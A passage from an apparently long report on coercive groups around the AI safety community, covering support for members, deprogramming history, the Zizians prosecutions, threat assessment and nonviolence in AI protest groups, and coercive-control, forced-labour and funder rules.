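There are no trials of how to help a friend in a coercive group. The nearest good evidence comes from families of heavy drinkers. In 1999 William Miller, Robert Meyers and Scott Tonigan randomly assigned 130 relatives and friends of drinkers who refused treatment to one of three programmes. One taught them to stay close, reward sober behaviour and suggest treatment at a good moment, and 64% of those drinkers entered treatment. Another prepared them for a surprise family confrontation, and 30% entered treatment. This rate was lower mainly because most families could not bring themselves to hold the confrontation. The third encouraged them to detach and look after themselves, and 13% entered treatment. Being in a coercive group differs from heavy drinking, but the result is a reason to prefer patience to a surprise confrontation.

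- *Keep in touch.* Send short messages about ordinary things, invite her to birthdays, and carry on if she doesn't answer. Don't make contact conditional on her leaving.
- *Ask instead of attacking.* If her brother calls the group a cult, she will probably defend it. He could ask instead, "What happens when somebody disagrees with him?" He doesn't need to argue about AI, and may lose her trust if he does.
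- *Offer something definite.* "You can have the back bedroom until June, and I'll pay for the train" is more useful than "I'm always here for you." She may turn it down now and remember it in four months.
- *Let her leave without confessing.* She may still believe in the mission and miss the people. A relative who needs her to admit that it was all a mistake is setting another condition.

If she is in danger, getting help takes priority over all of this. Her family should call the emergency services if she talks about killing herself, is too ill to look after herself, or if somebody is hurting her or stopping her from leaving, even if she is furious with them afterwards. If children are at risk, they should tell the child protection authorities. Strange beliefs, long hours and a change in appearance are not emergencies.

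### Deprogramming and exit counselling

From the early 1970s some American parents took the more drastic step of hiring people to seize their adult children, lock them in a house or motel room, and argue with them for days until they renounced the group. Ted Patrick, the best known of those hired, began in 1971 after a religious group approached his teenage son. Defenders of the practice reasoned that brainwashed people could not choose freely, so force would restore their freedom. The mass deaths at Jonestown in 1978 made the parents' fear easy to understand, and some of the people seized, including Hassan, were later grateful.

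Courts were inconsistent at first. Some judges made parents the temporary legal guardians of adult converts, until a California appeal court overturned such orders in *Katz v. Superior Court* in 1977. The court saw no way to judge whether a conversion was genuine without judging the religion. In 1980, Minnesota's supreme court sided with the parents of a woman who began to go along with her deprogramming after a few days, holding that they had not falsely imprisoned her. The same year, a California jury convicted Patrick of kidnapping a 26-year-old waitress.

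The decisive American case involved Jason Scott, an 18-year-old member of a Pentecostal church in Washington State. In 1991 three men hired by his mother's deprogrammer handcuffed and gagged him and held him for five days. He pretended to give in, escaped and sued. In 1995 a jury awarded him nearly $5 million, and the Cult Awareness Network, one of whose volunteers had referred his mother to the deprogrammer, went bankrupt. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights found that Spain had violated six people's right to liberty when police handed them to their families for ten days of deprogramming in a hotel.

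Many scholars objected that deprogrammers did what they accused groups of doing, isolating people and wearing them down until they agreed. They also doubted that force was needed, since most members leave anyway. The method may have harmed people too. James Lewis and David Bromley (1987) asked 154 former members about symptoms such as nightmares, memory gaps and drifting into altered states. The 36 whom deprogrammers had seized reported the most symptoms, the 29 who had counselling voluntarily reported fewer, and the 89 who had neither reported the fewest. This undermines the claim that the groups alone caused the symptoms, but it can't prove that force did, because families may have sent deprogrammers after the people who were already worst off.

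Exit counselling replaced deprogramming during the 1980s and 1990s. A counsellor, often with a former member, spends a few days talking to a current member about how her group works and what it has not told her. She knows who the counsellor is and can end the conversation at any time. But families sometimes surprise her with the meeting, and it is not voluntary if she has no way to leave, for example because it is in a remote cabin and her father has the car keys. She should be able to go back to the group that same evening. No controlled trial shows that exit counselling works, and in many places anyone can offer it, so a family should ask about training, fees and past complaints. For someone who has already left and is struggling, a licensed therapist is usually a better choice.

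### What an organisation owes someone who leaves

An organisation that believes its work may save humanity can easily treat a resignation as desertion. It owes someone who resigns much the same things any decent employer does, plus a few that matter more in a small field.

- *References*: her dates, role and main work, in a text she has seen, whether or not her manager is angry. The organisation still has to answer honestly if a future employer asks about findings of misconduct.
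- *Money*: all pay, expenses and earned equity, on time, and without having to sign anything new. This is separate from any payment to cover the cost of moving out.
- *Private disclosures*: the return or destruction of notes and recordings from debugging or similar sessions. Someone who has told colleagues about her affairs or her breakdown may stay silent for fear that they will repeat it.
- *A way back*: access to public events, credit for her research, an introduction to at least one other employer, and permission to apply again. Managers tell staff plainly that they may stay friends with her.
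- *Freedom to describe what happened*: a sentence such as "You may tell anyone about your own experience here, good or bad." A separate list names the technical details she must keep secret and says until when.

Some departing staff want a promise of silence themselves, particularly if both sides of a dispute could tell embarrassing stories, and a settlement can bring them money without years in court. For these reasons, it is fair to allow such a promise in rare cases. It should bind the organisation's leaders equally, and the employee should be the one to ask for it, after advice from her own lawyer and with time to change her mind. It should never cover crimes, safety risks or what she tells a doctor. CEA's settlement with Fran included no promise of silence, which shows that an organisation can settle without one.

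## Responding to signs of violence

Most people who fall out with a demanding group never hurt anyone. The Zizians, a small group near the AI safety community, are a rare exception. Outsiders named them after Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities describe as their leader. According to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), her lawyers say she avoids the term and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult. Six people have died since 2022 in events linked to the group, including two of its members.

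### From a protest to six deaths

LaSota grew up in Alaska, studied computer engineering and moved to the Bay Area around 2016, hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. She attended CFAR workshops, met other young rationalists and wrote a blog. She came to regard MIRI and CFAR as corrupt. KYW Newsradio's *Delaware County woman faces trial this week for crimes* lists the group's main concerns as veganism, sleep deprivation, an apocalyptic fear of AI, and the idea that each half of the brain has its own gender.

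In November 2019 LaSota and three others drove to a retreat centre in Sonoma County, California, where CFAR was holding a reunion. They wore masks and robes and blocked the way out with vehicles. Sheriff's deputies arrested the four, who later sued over their treatment. In August 2022 the coast guard searched San Francisco Bay after a report that she had fallen from a boat, and a newspaper printed her obituary. The authorities allege that she faked her death to escape the charges from the protest, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*.

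The six deaths happened in four incidents:

- *Vallejo, California, November 2022*: attackers badly wounded Curtis Lind, a landlord who was about to evict several members of the group over unpaid rent. Lind shot two people and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian, who had been at the 2019 protest.
- *Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022*: someone shot Rita and Richard Zajko in their home on the 30th birthday of their daughter Michelle, a member of the group. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car pulling up and a voice shouting "Mom!"
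- *Vallejo, 17 January 2025*: someone stabbed Lind to death. He was 82 and due to testify about the 2022 attack.
- *Coventry, Vermont, 20 January 2025*: the border agent David Maland and a group member, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shooting during a traffic stop.

Not all of the six deaths that news reports often link to the group were killings by the group. Lind shot Borhanian, and a border agent shot Bauckholt. Prosecutors have charged group members or associates with killing the other four people.

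### Where the cases stand

| Defendant | Main charges | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents; gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland | Charged with murder in June 2026; denies it |
| Ziz LaSota | Possessing guns as a fugitive (federal); gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland | Pleaded not guilty to the federal charge; will represent herself |
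| Daniel Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland | Charges pending in June 2026 |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland and assault on two other agents | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | The 2022 attack on Lind | Trial repeatedly postponed by February 2026; Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty |

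The case against Zajko seems to be circumstantial. Barmann (2026) reports in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* that the district attorney acknowledged there was still no "smoking gun". The district attorney believes Zajko did not act alone, and he did not say that she fired the shots. She had been estranged from her parents for about a year, and her mother had texted her an apology for the rift a few hours before the shooting. Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself, but the prosecutor says at least two people entered the house that night.

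LaSota's known charges don't include any of the killings. The claim that she ordered or inspired them is an inference from her writing and her place in the group. In March 2026 her lawyer questioned whether she was fit to stand trial, telling the court that LaSota had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring (CP24, 2026). A judge later granted an evaluation. On 12 November, Fenton reported that LaSota would conduct her own defence (*Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*, 2026). American judges may allow this only if the defendant is competent to stand trial.

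The two sides in the Vermont case describe the shooting differently. Federal investigators say that Youngblut got out of the car, drew a pistol and fired at Maland without warning, and that another agent then wounded her and killed Bauckholt, who was trying to draw a gun. Her lawyer says that agents forced the pair out near the end of a 36-minute stop and that at least one agent fired (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). The defence also says agents wanted to detain the two for "alien smuggling" despite knowing that Bauckholt, a German, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026).

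On 28 September, at the first hearing in more than a year, the judge complained about how slowly the government was sharing evidence. She set another hearing for 23 November and promised regular ones after that (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). The lawyers had not yet agreed a timetable for pretrial motions, so a trial is probably some way off.

### Why it may have happened

One explanation is a theory about how to make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a person should choose as if setting a policy that others can predict. For instance, someone known never to pay blackmailers may receive fewer threats. According to several journalists, LaSota took this much further, arguing that a person under threat should always escalate and never surrender, so that nobody would dare to make threats.

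This is a poor policy even if one accepts the theory. Suppose fighting a landlord is 50 times as bad for someone as giving in to him. Always fighting is better only if it prevents enough confrontations.

- Cost of giving in each time, over 100 confrontations: 100 × 1 = 100.
- Cost of always fighting, if the policy prevents 98 of them: 2 × 50 = 100.

The policy therefore has to deter more than 98% of confrontations. A landlord who has never read the blog doesn't know about the policy, so it can't deter him.

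If the prosecutors are right, the theory fits the first Vallejo attack and the Vermont shooting reasonably well, since an eviction and a traffic stop can both feel like threats. It doesn't fit the deaths of the Zajkos, because the last known message from Rita Zajko to her daughter was an attempt to make peace. Many other people have read about this kind of decision theory and hurt nobody.

Snyder, the accused man who seems to have known LaSota, the group's leader, mainly through her blog, was also close to someone in the group. Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* reports that he and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence in November 2024. This weakens his case as evidence for the power of ideas, because we can't separate the effect of the blog from the effect of the relationship.

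Isolation is a second explanation. Members lived on boats and in box trucks, and several had cut off their families. Youngblut's parents reported her missing in 2024 and told police they feared she was in a controlling relationship. Some members also tried sleeping with half of the brain at a time, but nobody has published evidence of how much the defendants were sleeping before each incident. Residents of MAPLE also slept little and lived in isolation, but Hubbard describes no killings there.

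Some members may have been mentally ill. Courts have considered whether LaSota and Dao are fit for trial, but a defendant's state of mind after a year or more in jail is weak evidence of what it was in 2022. Mental illness also can't easily explain why several people with different histories ended up in the same group and, allegedly, in the same conflicts.

The fourth explanation is that conflict with landlords, police and relatives escalated, much as Hall describes in apocalyptic groups. Zajko, for example, has written that the authorities arrested her and her friends to stop them from clearing Youngblut. This explanation covers the eviction and the traffic stop but again not the Zajkos, who had apparently threatened nobody. The eviction and the trial at which Lind was to testify were both scheduled in advance, and people worried about a hostile group can take extra care around such dates.

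All four explanations could be partly true, and the defendants may have had different reasons. Trials may provide better evidence, especially about who planned what.

### What people around the group saw and could have done

Before November 2019, rationalists mainly saw an intense young woman with strange theories and a few devoted friends. This did not justify calling the police. They could lawfully argue with her, decline to house her, keep her away from events and stay in touch with newcomers who were growing closer to her, all of which would have been reasonable even if nobody had ever died.

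The protest was a much clearer warning because the group blocked other people's way out. CFAR's staff called the police, and people in the community began to avoid the four protesters. An organisation in that position can also ask a Californian court for a workplace violence restraining order if someone has made a credible threat against an employee. The organisation needs evidence of the threat, and fear of someone's blog would not be enough.

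By October 2021 the psychiatrist who commented on Taylor's account was publicly linking several breakdowns to the Zizians. An anonymous website also warned about the group. These warnings may have protected some people, but they couldn't reach anyone who had already stopped trusting the community. Community members could have kept a single dated record of incidents, given it to the police, and offered worried parents the name of someone who knew the group.

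After the attack on Lind, the main responsibility lay with the authorities. Police in Pennsylvania briefly detained Zajko in January 2023 and released her without charge. They charged LaSota, who was staying at the same hotel, with obstructing the investigation, and she later disappeared. Courts can sometimes record an elderly witness's testimony before trial, which removes part of the motive for killing him. Police can also help him move. Friends of the defendants could do neither, but anyone who knew of a plan to harm Lind could have reported it.

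James Broadwater, a Maryland landowner, set a good example for bystanders. In February 2025 he found LaSota and Zajko parked near his home in box trucks. He told them they could stay until morning, talked to his wife and called the state police. WHYY reports that a dispatcher had told the responding trooper about an Associated Press article on the group, published the day before. Broadwater didn't need to identify the strangers before calling, and he left removing them to the police.

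Nobody can show that any single step would have saved a life. Two people died in the Vermont shooting even though officers had watched Youngblut and Bauckholt for six days, after people noticed their tactical clothing and a holstered gun.

### How threat assessment works

Threat assessment is a procedure for judging whether someone is moving towards violence and finding ways to prevent it. Schools and workplaces usually give the job to a small team that includes a manager, someone with mental health training and someone who can contact the police. The team collects what different people know, because a teacher may have heard a threat while a friend has seen a gun.

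In 1999 Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil published a study, done for the US Secret Service, of 83 people who had attacked or come close to attacking prominent Americans. They found no useful profile, and few of the 83 had threatened their targets directly. A later study by the Secret Service and the Department of Education examined 37 school attacks. In 81% of them, at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning something. Only 17% of attackers had threatened their target directly.

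These studies examined only known attacks, so they can't show how many other students talked about violence and never acted on it. They are still a good reason to make it easy for friends to report what they have heard.

In 2012 Reid Meloy and colleagues described eight warning behaviours, of which friends and colleagues are perhaps most likely to notice five:

- *Planning*: he researches a target, gets a weapon or practises using it.
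- *Fixation*: he thinks about one person or grievance so much that his work and friendships suffer.
- *Identification*: he starts to see himself as a soldier, or admires earlier attackers.
- *Leakage*: he tells a third person that he intends to hurt someone.
- *Last resort*: he says that nothing except violence is left and that time has run out.

The last of these is hard to judge in AI safety, where many calm people believe that time is short. A researcher who says "we have two years" is stating a forecast, but one who adds "so I have no choice about what I do to them" is using that forecast to excuse violence.

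High estimates of extinction risk, odd theories, black clothes and a psychiatric diagnosis are, by themselves, poor signs that someone may become violent. So is being vegan or transgender, although reports on the Zizians often mention both. An organisation that treats these traits as warnings will offend many harmless people and lead them to hide their problems from it.

A test for future attackers would have the same weakness as a checklist for coercive groups, and the weakness would be worse because attackers are much rarer. If one person in a community of 10,000 will attempt an attack this year, a test that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would probably flag that person, along with about 100 people who will not attempt one.

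- Expected attackers flagged: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- Others flagged: 0.01 × 9,999, or about 100.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged people would be attackers, and no real test is nearly this accurate. A good team therefore asks what is going wrong in the person's life instead of trying to predict who will kill. It begins with help that would not harm an innocent person, such as counselling or a way to settle the grievance.

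Some evidence suggests that this approach is fairer. In 2012 Dewey Cornell and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned 40 schools either to use threat assessment or to wait before starting it. Among 201 students who had made threats, those at schools using threat assessment were more likely to get counselling and less likely to get a long suspension. School attacks are too rare for a trial of that size to show whether threat assessment prevented any.

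### A volunteer who stops debating

Suppose a volunteer for a group that campaigns against superintelligence has argued about AI timelines in its chat every evening for a year, then stops. He gives his bicycle to a housemate and tells the coordinator that the time for talking is over and somebody has to be ready for sacrifice.

When a member talks about sacrifice, he might mean a hunger strike, an arrest, suicide or an attack. The coordinator should ask him the same day, somewhere quiet and with a colleague nearby: "What do you mean by sacrifice? Are you thinking of killing yourself? Are you thinking of hurting anyone?" A 2014 review by Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues found no study in which asking about suicide had significantly increased suicidal thoughts, though some people avoid the question because they fear putting the idea in someone's head.

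| What she learns | Whom she tells | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| He plans to sit in a doorway and accept arrest | The organiser of the protest | He gets training and a lawyer's number, and she asks how he is a week later |
| He is thinking of suicide | A crisis service, and someone he trusts | A friend stays with him and removes anything he might use |
| He says a named engineer "deserves what's coming", but she knows of no plan | Two designated colleagues and an outside threat assessor, that day | They ask his friends about weapons, recent losses and interest in the engineer's movements |
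| He has bought a gun and looked up the engineer's address | The police at once, then the engineer's employer | Nobody from the group confronts him |

Calling the police carries risks, because officers may be armed and know little about mental illness, and a report can affect an innocent man for years. If he has no weapon, target or plan, a crisis team or clinician is usually a better first call. Once he has a weapon and a target, the engineer's safety outweighs these risks and any promise to keep the conversation private. More than twenty American states let a court temporarily take guns from someone who is dangerous. In California, relatives, the police, employers and some co-workers can apply for such an order.

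He has to stop attending protests and lose access to money and contact lists. The coordinator may also want to expel him that evening and announce it in the chat, but expulsion may cut him off from the last people who could talk him out of violence or notice that he was getting worse. One person he likes, who feels safe doing so, should keep in touch with him. If it turns out he meant a hunger strike, the coordinator should correct what she told others and set a date for deleting her notes.

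### Threats linked to fear of AI

Stop AI, a group that has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, had to decide how to respond to signs of violence in November 2025. In a public statement, it said that one of its founders had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's funds, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The member feared the founder might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. Stop AI kept him away from the money, told the police and expelled him. When members met him later that day, he accepted responsibility, and they did not think he was an immediate threat.

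On the morning of 21 November, they found his home unlocked, with no sign of him. They alerted the large AI companies and published what they knew, adding that he might be a danger to himself and that they knew of no specific threat. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside. His disappearance is not evidence that he planned an attack.

Stop AI acted quickly on most of what mattered, and it accepted public embarrassment to warn people who might be at risk. Someone might have stayed with him the night before he vanished, though that is easier to see in hindsight. A volunteer group can't ask a member to stay with a man who has just assaulted a colleague, but a local crisis team or a relative might have been able to stay.

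In April 2026, police in San Francisco arrested a 20-year-old man after somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Prosecutors say the man had written about the danger of AI to humanity. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most powerful AI projects, condemned the attack and acknowledged that he had used its public chat server. Any large public forum has some users its moderators know nothing about, so his presence there doesn't make PauseAI responsible. Two incidents are too few to show a trend.

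### How protest groups can police themselves

Civil disobedience is peaceful when people break a law openly, hurt nobody and accept arrest. Protesters who sit in front of OpenAI's doors and give the police their names are protesting in this way. The people who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025 were also peaceful, and they broke no law. The 2019 protest at CFAR's reunion differed because the protesters hid their faces and blocked other people's way out, although nobody was injured. An AI company that reports every sit-in as a terrorist threat will make it harder for police to recognise a real threat, and may persuade some protesters that peaceful methods don't work.

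Protest movements have long had their own discipline. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, civil rights volunteers signed a card promising to refrain from "the violence of fist, tongue, or heart", and organisers trained them to stay calm when people attacked them. A small AI protest group can copy much of this cheaply:

- Everyone signs a nonviolence pledge and trains before their first protest.
- Two people must approve any large payment, so nobody can buy a weapon with the group's money.
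- Nobody shares home addresses or protests at an employee's home.
- Stewards at each protest can send a member home.
- A named person takes reports about members who talk of violence, and knows whom to call.

A volunteer will probably ask why nonviolence should still apply if the companies might kill everyone. An organiser who only answers that violence is against the rules may not persuade him. She can say that a company with thousands of staff would replace a murdered engineer within weeks, and that the murder would give it a reason to hide its work and dismiss its critics. In a 2011 study of 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns had different aims and opponents, so the figures may not apply to campaigns about AI.

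She should also tell the volunteer that the engineer has a right to live, and would have it even if killing him worked. If he answers that a few lives don't count against eight billion, she should stop debating and ask him whether he is thinking of hurting someone.

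## What law, regulators and funders can require

A founder who controls his group's money, housing and board can ignore complaints about him. Someone outside the group then has to stop him, usually a prosecutor, a regulator, an employment tribunal or a funder. Prosecution can lead to prison, but usually only years after the harm. A funder can act within a week on much weaker evidence, but is more likely to be wrong.

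### England and France

In England and Wales, prosecutors must prove four things to convict someone of controlling or coercive behaviour under the Serious Crime Act 2015:

- *Conduct*: he repeatedly or continuously controlled or coerced her.
- *Connection*: they were partners, former partners or relatives.
- *Effect*: she feared violence at least twice, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted her daily life.
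- *Knowledge*: he knew, or ought to have known, that his behaviour would have this effect.

In England and Wales, the offence of controlling or coercive behaviour carries a maximum sentence of five years. Government guidance quoted in The Family Survival Trust's *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (2025) describes controlling behaviour as making someone dependent by cutting them off from support, exploiting their resources and removing their means of escape. A research director who did all of this to an employee would commit the offence only if the two were also partners or relatives.

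The Labour MP Sam Carling called for new legislation in *Change the law to protect against abuse by cults and religious groups* (Carling, 2026) and raised the issue in the House of Commons the same day, 16 November. He wanted coercive control law to cover religious settings, according to Freethinkers International's *MPs ask for action against abuse in high-control religious groups* (2026). The minister promised him a meeting but no new law. If Parliament extended the offence only to religious settings, it would still not cover a shared house of AI researchers.

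Prosecutors can sometimes use long-established criminal laws against a group's leader. In 2016 a London judge sentenced Aravindan Balakrishnan, who had led a tiny Maoist commune for decades, to 23 years in prison for offences including rape and false imprisonment. Prosecutors did not have to show that he ran a cult. But these laws don't cover a leader who isolates and exhausts his followers without assaulting them or locking them in.

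France has gone further by making it a crime, under a 2001 law, to abuse someone's state of "psychological or physical subjection". Prosecutors must show that serious or repeated pressure, or techniques that can alter judgement, put the victim in that state, and that the defendant used it to lead the victim into something that seriously harmed them, such as giving away their savings. In May 2024 the French parliament added an offence of putting or keeping someone in subjection, which applies if this seriously damages the person's health or leads them into something that seriously harms them. The basic maximum penalty for each offence is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000, with higher penalties for leaders of groups that practise subjection.

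The English offence depends on fear or distress that a witness can describe. A French court must decide whether someone's judgement was altered, a question close to the one that has divided Singer's supporters and critics since the 1980s.

### Forced labour and racketeering in the United States

American prosecutors have used laws written for traffickers and organised crime. The U.S. Code's *Forced labor* (2024) makes it a crime to knowingly obtain a person's work through force, serious harm or abuse of the law, through threats of any of these, or through a scheme meant to make the person believe that they or someone else will suffer serious harm if they stop. Since 2008, "serious harm" has included psychological, financial and reputational harm, provided it would compel a reasonable person in the same position to keep working.

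Prosecutors relied on this law against the leaders of OneTaste, a San Francisco company that sold courses in "orgasmic meditation", in which one person strokes a woman's genitals for 15 minutes. In June 2025 a jury in Brooklyn convicted the founder, Nicole Daedone, and the former head of sales, Rachel Cherwitz, of conspiracy to commit forced labour. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Onetaste Founder Nicole Daedone Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison* describes how the two women encouraged members to borrow money for courses, watched them in communal homes, collected their sexual histories and deprived them of sleep. Members often worked seven days a week for little or no pay. Several witnesses testified that Daedone and Cherwitz had coerced them into sex acts with investors or clients by threatening demotion, ostracism or ruin.

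In March 2026 the judge sentenced Daedone to nine years and Cherwitz to six and a half. She also ordered Daedone to forfeit $12 million and awarded seven victims about $888,000.

In *OneTaste Case Raises Questions Over Forced-Labor Conspiracy Charge*, Parlato objects that prosecutors never charged forced labour itself. To prove a conspiracy, they had to show that the defendants agreed to obtain work by illegal means, but not that they succeeded. One prosecutor told the jury that whether the victims had suffered serious harm was "absolutely not the question". This is ordinary conspiracy law, though it spared prosecutors from proving the most disputed point. People who plan a robbery can likewise be guilty even if they never get the money.

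The trial judge refused to acquit the women in August 2025 (Salvatore, 2025, *OneTaste Execs Lose Acquittal Bid In Forced Labor Case*). By May 2026 their lawyers had filed a notice of appeal to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. WTOP reports that the lawyer Alan Dershowitz also plans to ask President Trump to pardon them.

Keith Raniere, who led the self-improvement company NXIVM, faced a broader case. Women in a secret group within NXIVM had handed over nude photographs and damaging secrets as "collateral", which made them afraid to refuse orders or leave. In 2019 a jury convicted him of racketeering, sex trafficking, forced labour conspiracy and other crimes, and a judge later sentenced him to 120 years in prison. To prove racketeering, prosecutors must show that the defendant helped run an enterprise through a pattern of crimes from a fixed list, including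 at least two within ten years. A jury can therefore hear how a whole group worked, but only if its leaders committed crimes on the list. The Second Circuit upheld Raniere's convictions in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case the next year.

Former members who sue under the forced-labour law don't always win. Marc and Claire Headley sued after working very long hours for about $50 a week in the Church of Scientology's Sea Organization, but in 2012 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled against them. The judges noted that the couple had many chances to leave, and held that a church may stop associating with people who abandon it. A researcher in Berkeley who sued because her housemates shunned her after she quit would probably lose for the same reason. She would have a better case if the founder had threatened to publish notes from her debugging sessions unless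 she kept working.

### The inquiry in Victoria

The committee in the Australian state of Victoria wanted an offence designed for groups. It received 291 submissions, held eight days of hearings, and published 98 findings and 39 recommendations on 29 July 2026. In its questionnaire, 38% of respondents said a friend or relative had brought them into the group, according to Parliament of Victoria's *Impact of high-control groups revealed* (2025). The committee did not decide whether any particular group was coercive, and accepted that nobody can know how many coercive groups Victoria has, so its evidence is best read as a description of how people came to harm.

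The committee considered extending the state's family violence law and decided against it, because police might mistake victims for perpetrators in a group where members enforce the rules on each other. It wants the Victorian Law Reform Commission to draft a separate offence by July 2028 and the government to introduce a bill by February 2029. The main elements that the Parliament of Victoria committee asked the commission to consider are:

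- a sustained pattern of behaviour, including psychological pressure, isolation, surveillance and control of money;
- control so pervasive that it suppresses someone's capacity to "live, think, or act independently of the group";
- a defendant who intended to coerce or control the victim, or knew or ought to have known that the conduct would do so;
- no defence of apparent consent if the coercion itself produced that consent;
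- less blame for members who took part under duress or because they depended on the group.

The committee also asked for civil measures, such as protective orders, that courts could use before anyone had committed a crime.

The proposal's prospects are uncertain. Victoria elected a new government in November 2026, and the committee no longer exists. In *What Happens to the Cult Inquiry Now?*, McIvor (2026), a survivor who campaigns for the law, points out that three former committee members now sit on the government's side, but she expects the new premier to be tempted to shelve the reform to please religious conservatives. She adds that the coercive control offence Victoria passed this year covers only intimate partners. The government's formal response is due by late January 2027.

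### Whether these laws punish belief

Scholars of religion and civil libertarians fear that prosecutors will use such laws against unpopular beliefs. The National Law Review's *When Persuasion Becomes a Crime* (2026), an essay that sides with the OneTaste defendants, argues that their real offence was being persuasive. All nine women who testified for the prosecution had left voluntarily. A prosecutor asked the jury to count losing "your job or your friends or your family or your belief system" as serious harm. Asked how she could have been both happy and brainwashed, one witness replied that the happiness was part of the brainwashing. If a jury accepts this, a defendant can't use a member's contentment as evidence that she was free.

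The essay also claims that the theory reached the jury without any expert having to defend it. In 1990 a federal judge in California had excluded Singer's testimony on coercive persuasion as unscientific. Hassan has since spoken at at least four federal training events, and an FBI bulletin cited his BITE model. Nobody has shown that investigators can use BITE to distinguish abusive groups from merely strict ones, so an investigator who relied on it might suspect a harmless group, such as a monastery.

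Supporters of these laws reply that a court can judge conduct without judging belief. Blackmail uses only words, and few people defend it as free speech. The Victorian committee wants an offence that applies whatever a group believes and excludes harmless voluntary conduct. A defence lawyer quoted in Fortune (2025) said the OneTaste witnesses simply left when they no longer liked the organisation, but people who eventually escape a threat may still have worked under it for years.

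This reply works well for threats but badly for doctrines. Read literally, the American law could apply to a director who tells an unpaid researcher that people will die if she stops working. If he sincerely believes it, a court could hardly convict him without assessing his forecast about AI. If he instead threatens to ruin her references, the court doesn't have to assess any claim about AI. Prosecutors who pursue only threats of this second kind will miss some manipulative leaders, but they will also avoid prosecuting people for sincere warnings.

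Victoria's proposal could still apply to too many people. A housemate who spends an evening questioning a friend's commitment may think she is helping, yet a jury could find that she ought to have known better. If the friend's consent is no defence, she would have little else to argue. The high threshold of pervasive control is therefore the proposal's most important protection, and the commission should resist pressure to lower it.

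Some critics doubt that a new crime would help even the victims. VALS's *Addressing Coercive Control Without Criminalisation* (2022) calls such laws "blunt tools" in its title, and it concerned families, where the idea of coercive control is better established. *The criminalisation of coercive control* (2025), a national Australian study, found widespread but cautious support for criminalisation among victims of family violence. The Victorian committee found that Australia's existing forced-labour offences were broad enough to cover coercive groups but authorities had rarely applied them. Training police to use those offences would be quicker than waiting until 2029, though it would help only people whose groups had exploited their work.

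### Charity regulators and employment law

The Charity Commission for England and Wales expects trustees to take reasonable steps to protect everyone who comes into contact with their charity, including staff and volunteers, and to report serious incidents promptly. Trustees of an AI safety charity registered in England have the same duties. The Commission can open an inquiry, freeze bank accounts, and suspend or remove trustees. In 2019 it gave Oxfam an official warning over its handling of sexual misconduct by staff in Haiti.

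The commission doesn't resolve individual employment disputes, and it has no power over a private company or a group of friends who share a house. In the United States, the tax authority and state attorneys general look mainly at how charities use their money. The Victorian committee found that Australia's secrecy rules had left people who reported concerns unsure whether the national regulator had acted, which reduced their trust in it.

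Employment law is often more useful because an employee can enforce it without proving that anyone controlled her mind. Suppose a founder pays an assistant $1,000 a month in cash for a 40-hour week.

- Hours a month: 40 × 52 ÷ 12 = 173.
- Cash pay an hour: $1,000 ÷ 173 = $5.77.

This pay is below the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, and far below California's. Employers can sometimes count meals and lodging towards the minimum wage, but California caps the amount and requires the employee's voluntary written agreement. In Britain, an employer can't make someone work more than 48 hours a week on average without their written agreement, and can't punish them for refusing. British employers must take steps to prevent sexual harassment even if nobody has complained.

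Like whistleblower law, these rules often leave out volunteers and trainees, and an employee who believes she is helping to prevent extinction may never make a claim. A funder can ask about her hours and pay without waiting for a claim.

### What funders ask for

Large science funders already use grants to address harassment and bullying. Since 2018 the US National Science Foundation has required institutions to tell it within ten business days if they find that a lead researcher on one of its grants committed harassment. The same year Wellcome, a British health research charity, withdrew £3.5 million from a geneticist after an investigation into allegations of bullying.

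Grant agreements are usually private contracts, so a junior researcher in AI safety may not know what her employer has promised Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund about the treatment of staff. The large funders could solve this by publishing their standard terms and requiring grantees to give every worker a copy. The following draft would fit on a page:

A funder can attach conditions to a grant that protect everyone who works, trains or volunteers for the grantee, whoever pays them. Each person must have signed terms before starting, and employees must receive at least the legal minimum wage in cash. Nobody may rent a home from the person who decides their pay. Residents may stay for 60 days after their work ends, and someone other than the founder must hold money for anyone in the grantee's housing to move out. Managers may not conduct therapy or debugging with their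 staff, and the grantee may not host drug use. Each person must have the name of someone outside the grantee who takes complaints, and nobody can be required to keep quiet about how the grantee treated them. Someone independent of the founder must be able to dismiss the founder. If the grantee formally investigates a leader, it must tell the funder's safeguarding officer within ten working days, without naming the complainant. The funder must pay the cost of these conditions and may not ask about anyone's beliefs. If it ends the grant over misconduct, it must give written reasons, allow an appeal to someone who had no part in the decision, and give two more months' pay to staff who were not at fault.

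The opening sentence matters because founders can pay people with money from other sources, as Emerson Spartz did at Nonlinear. Conditions limited to grant-funded posts would not have covered Alice or Chloe.

### A shared house and an institute

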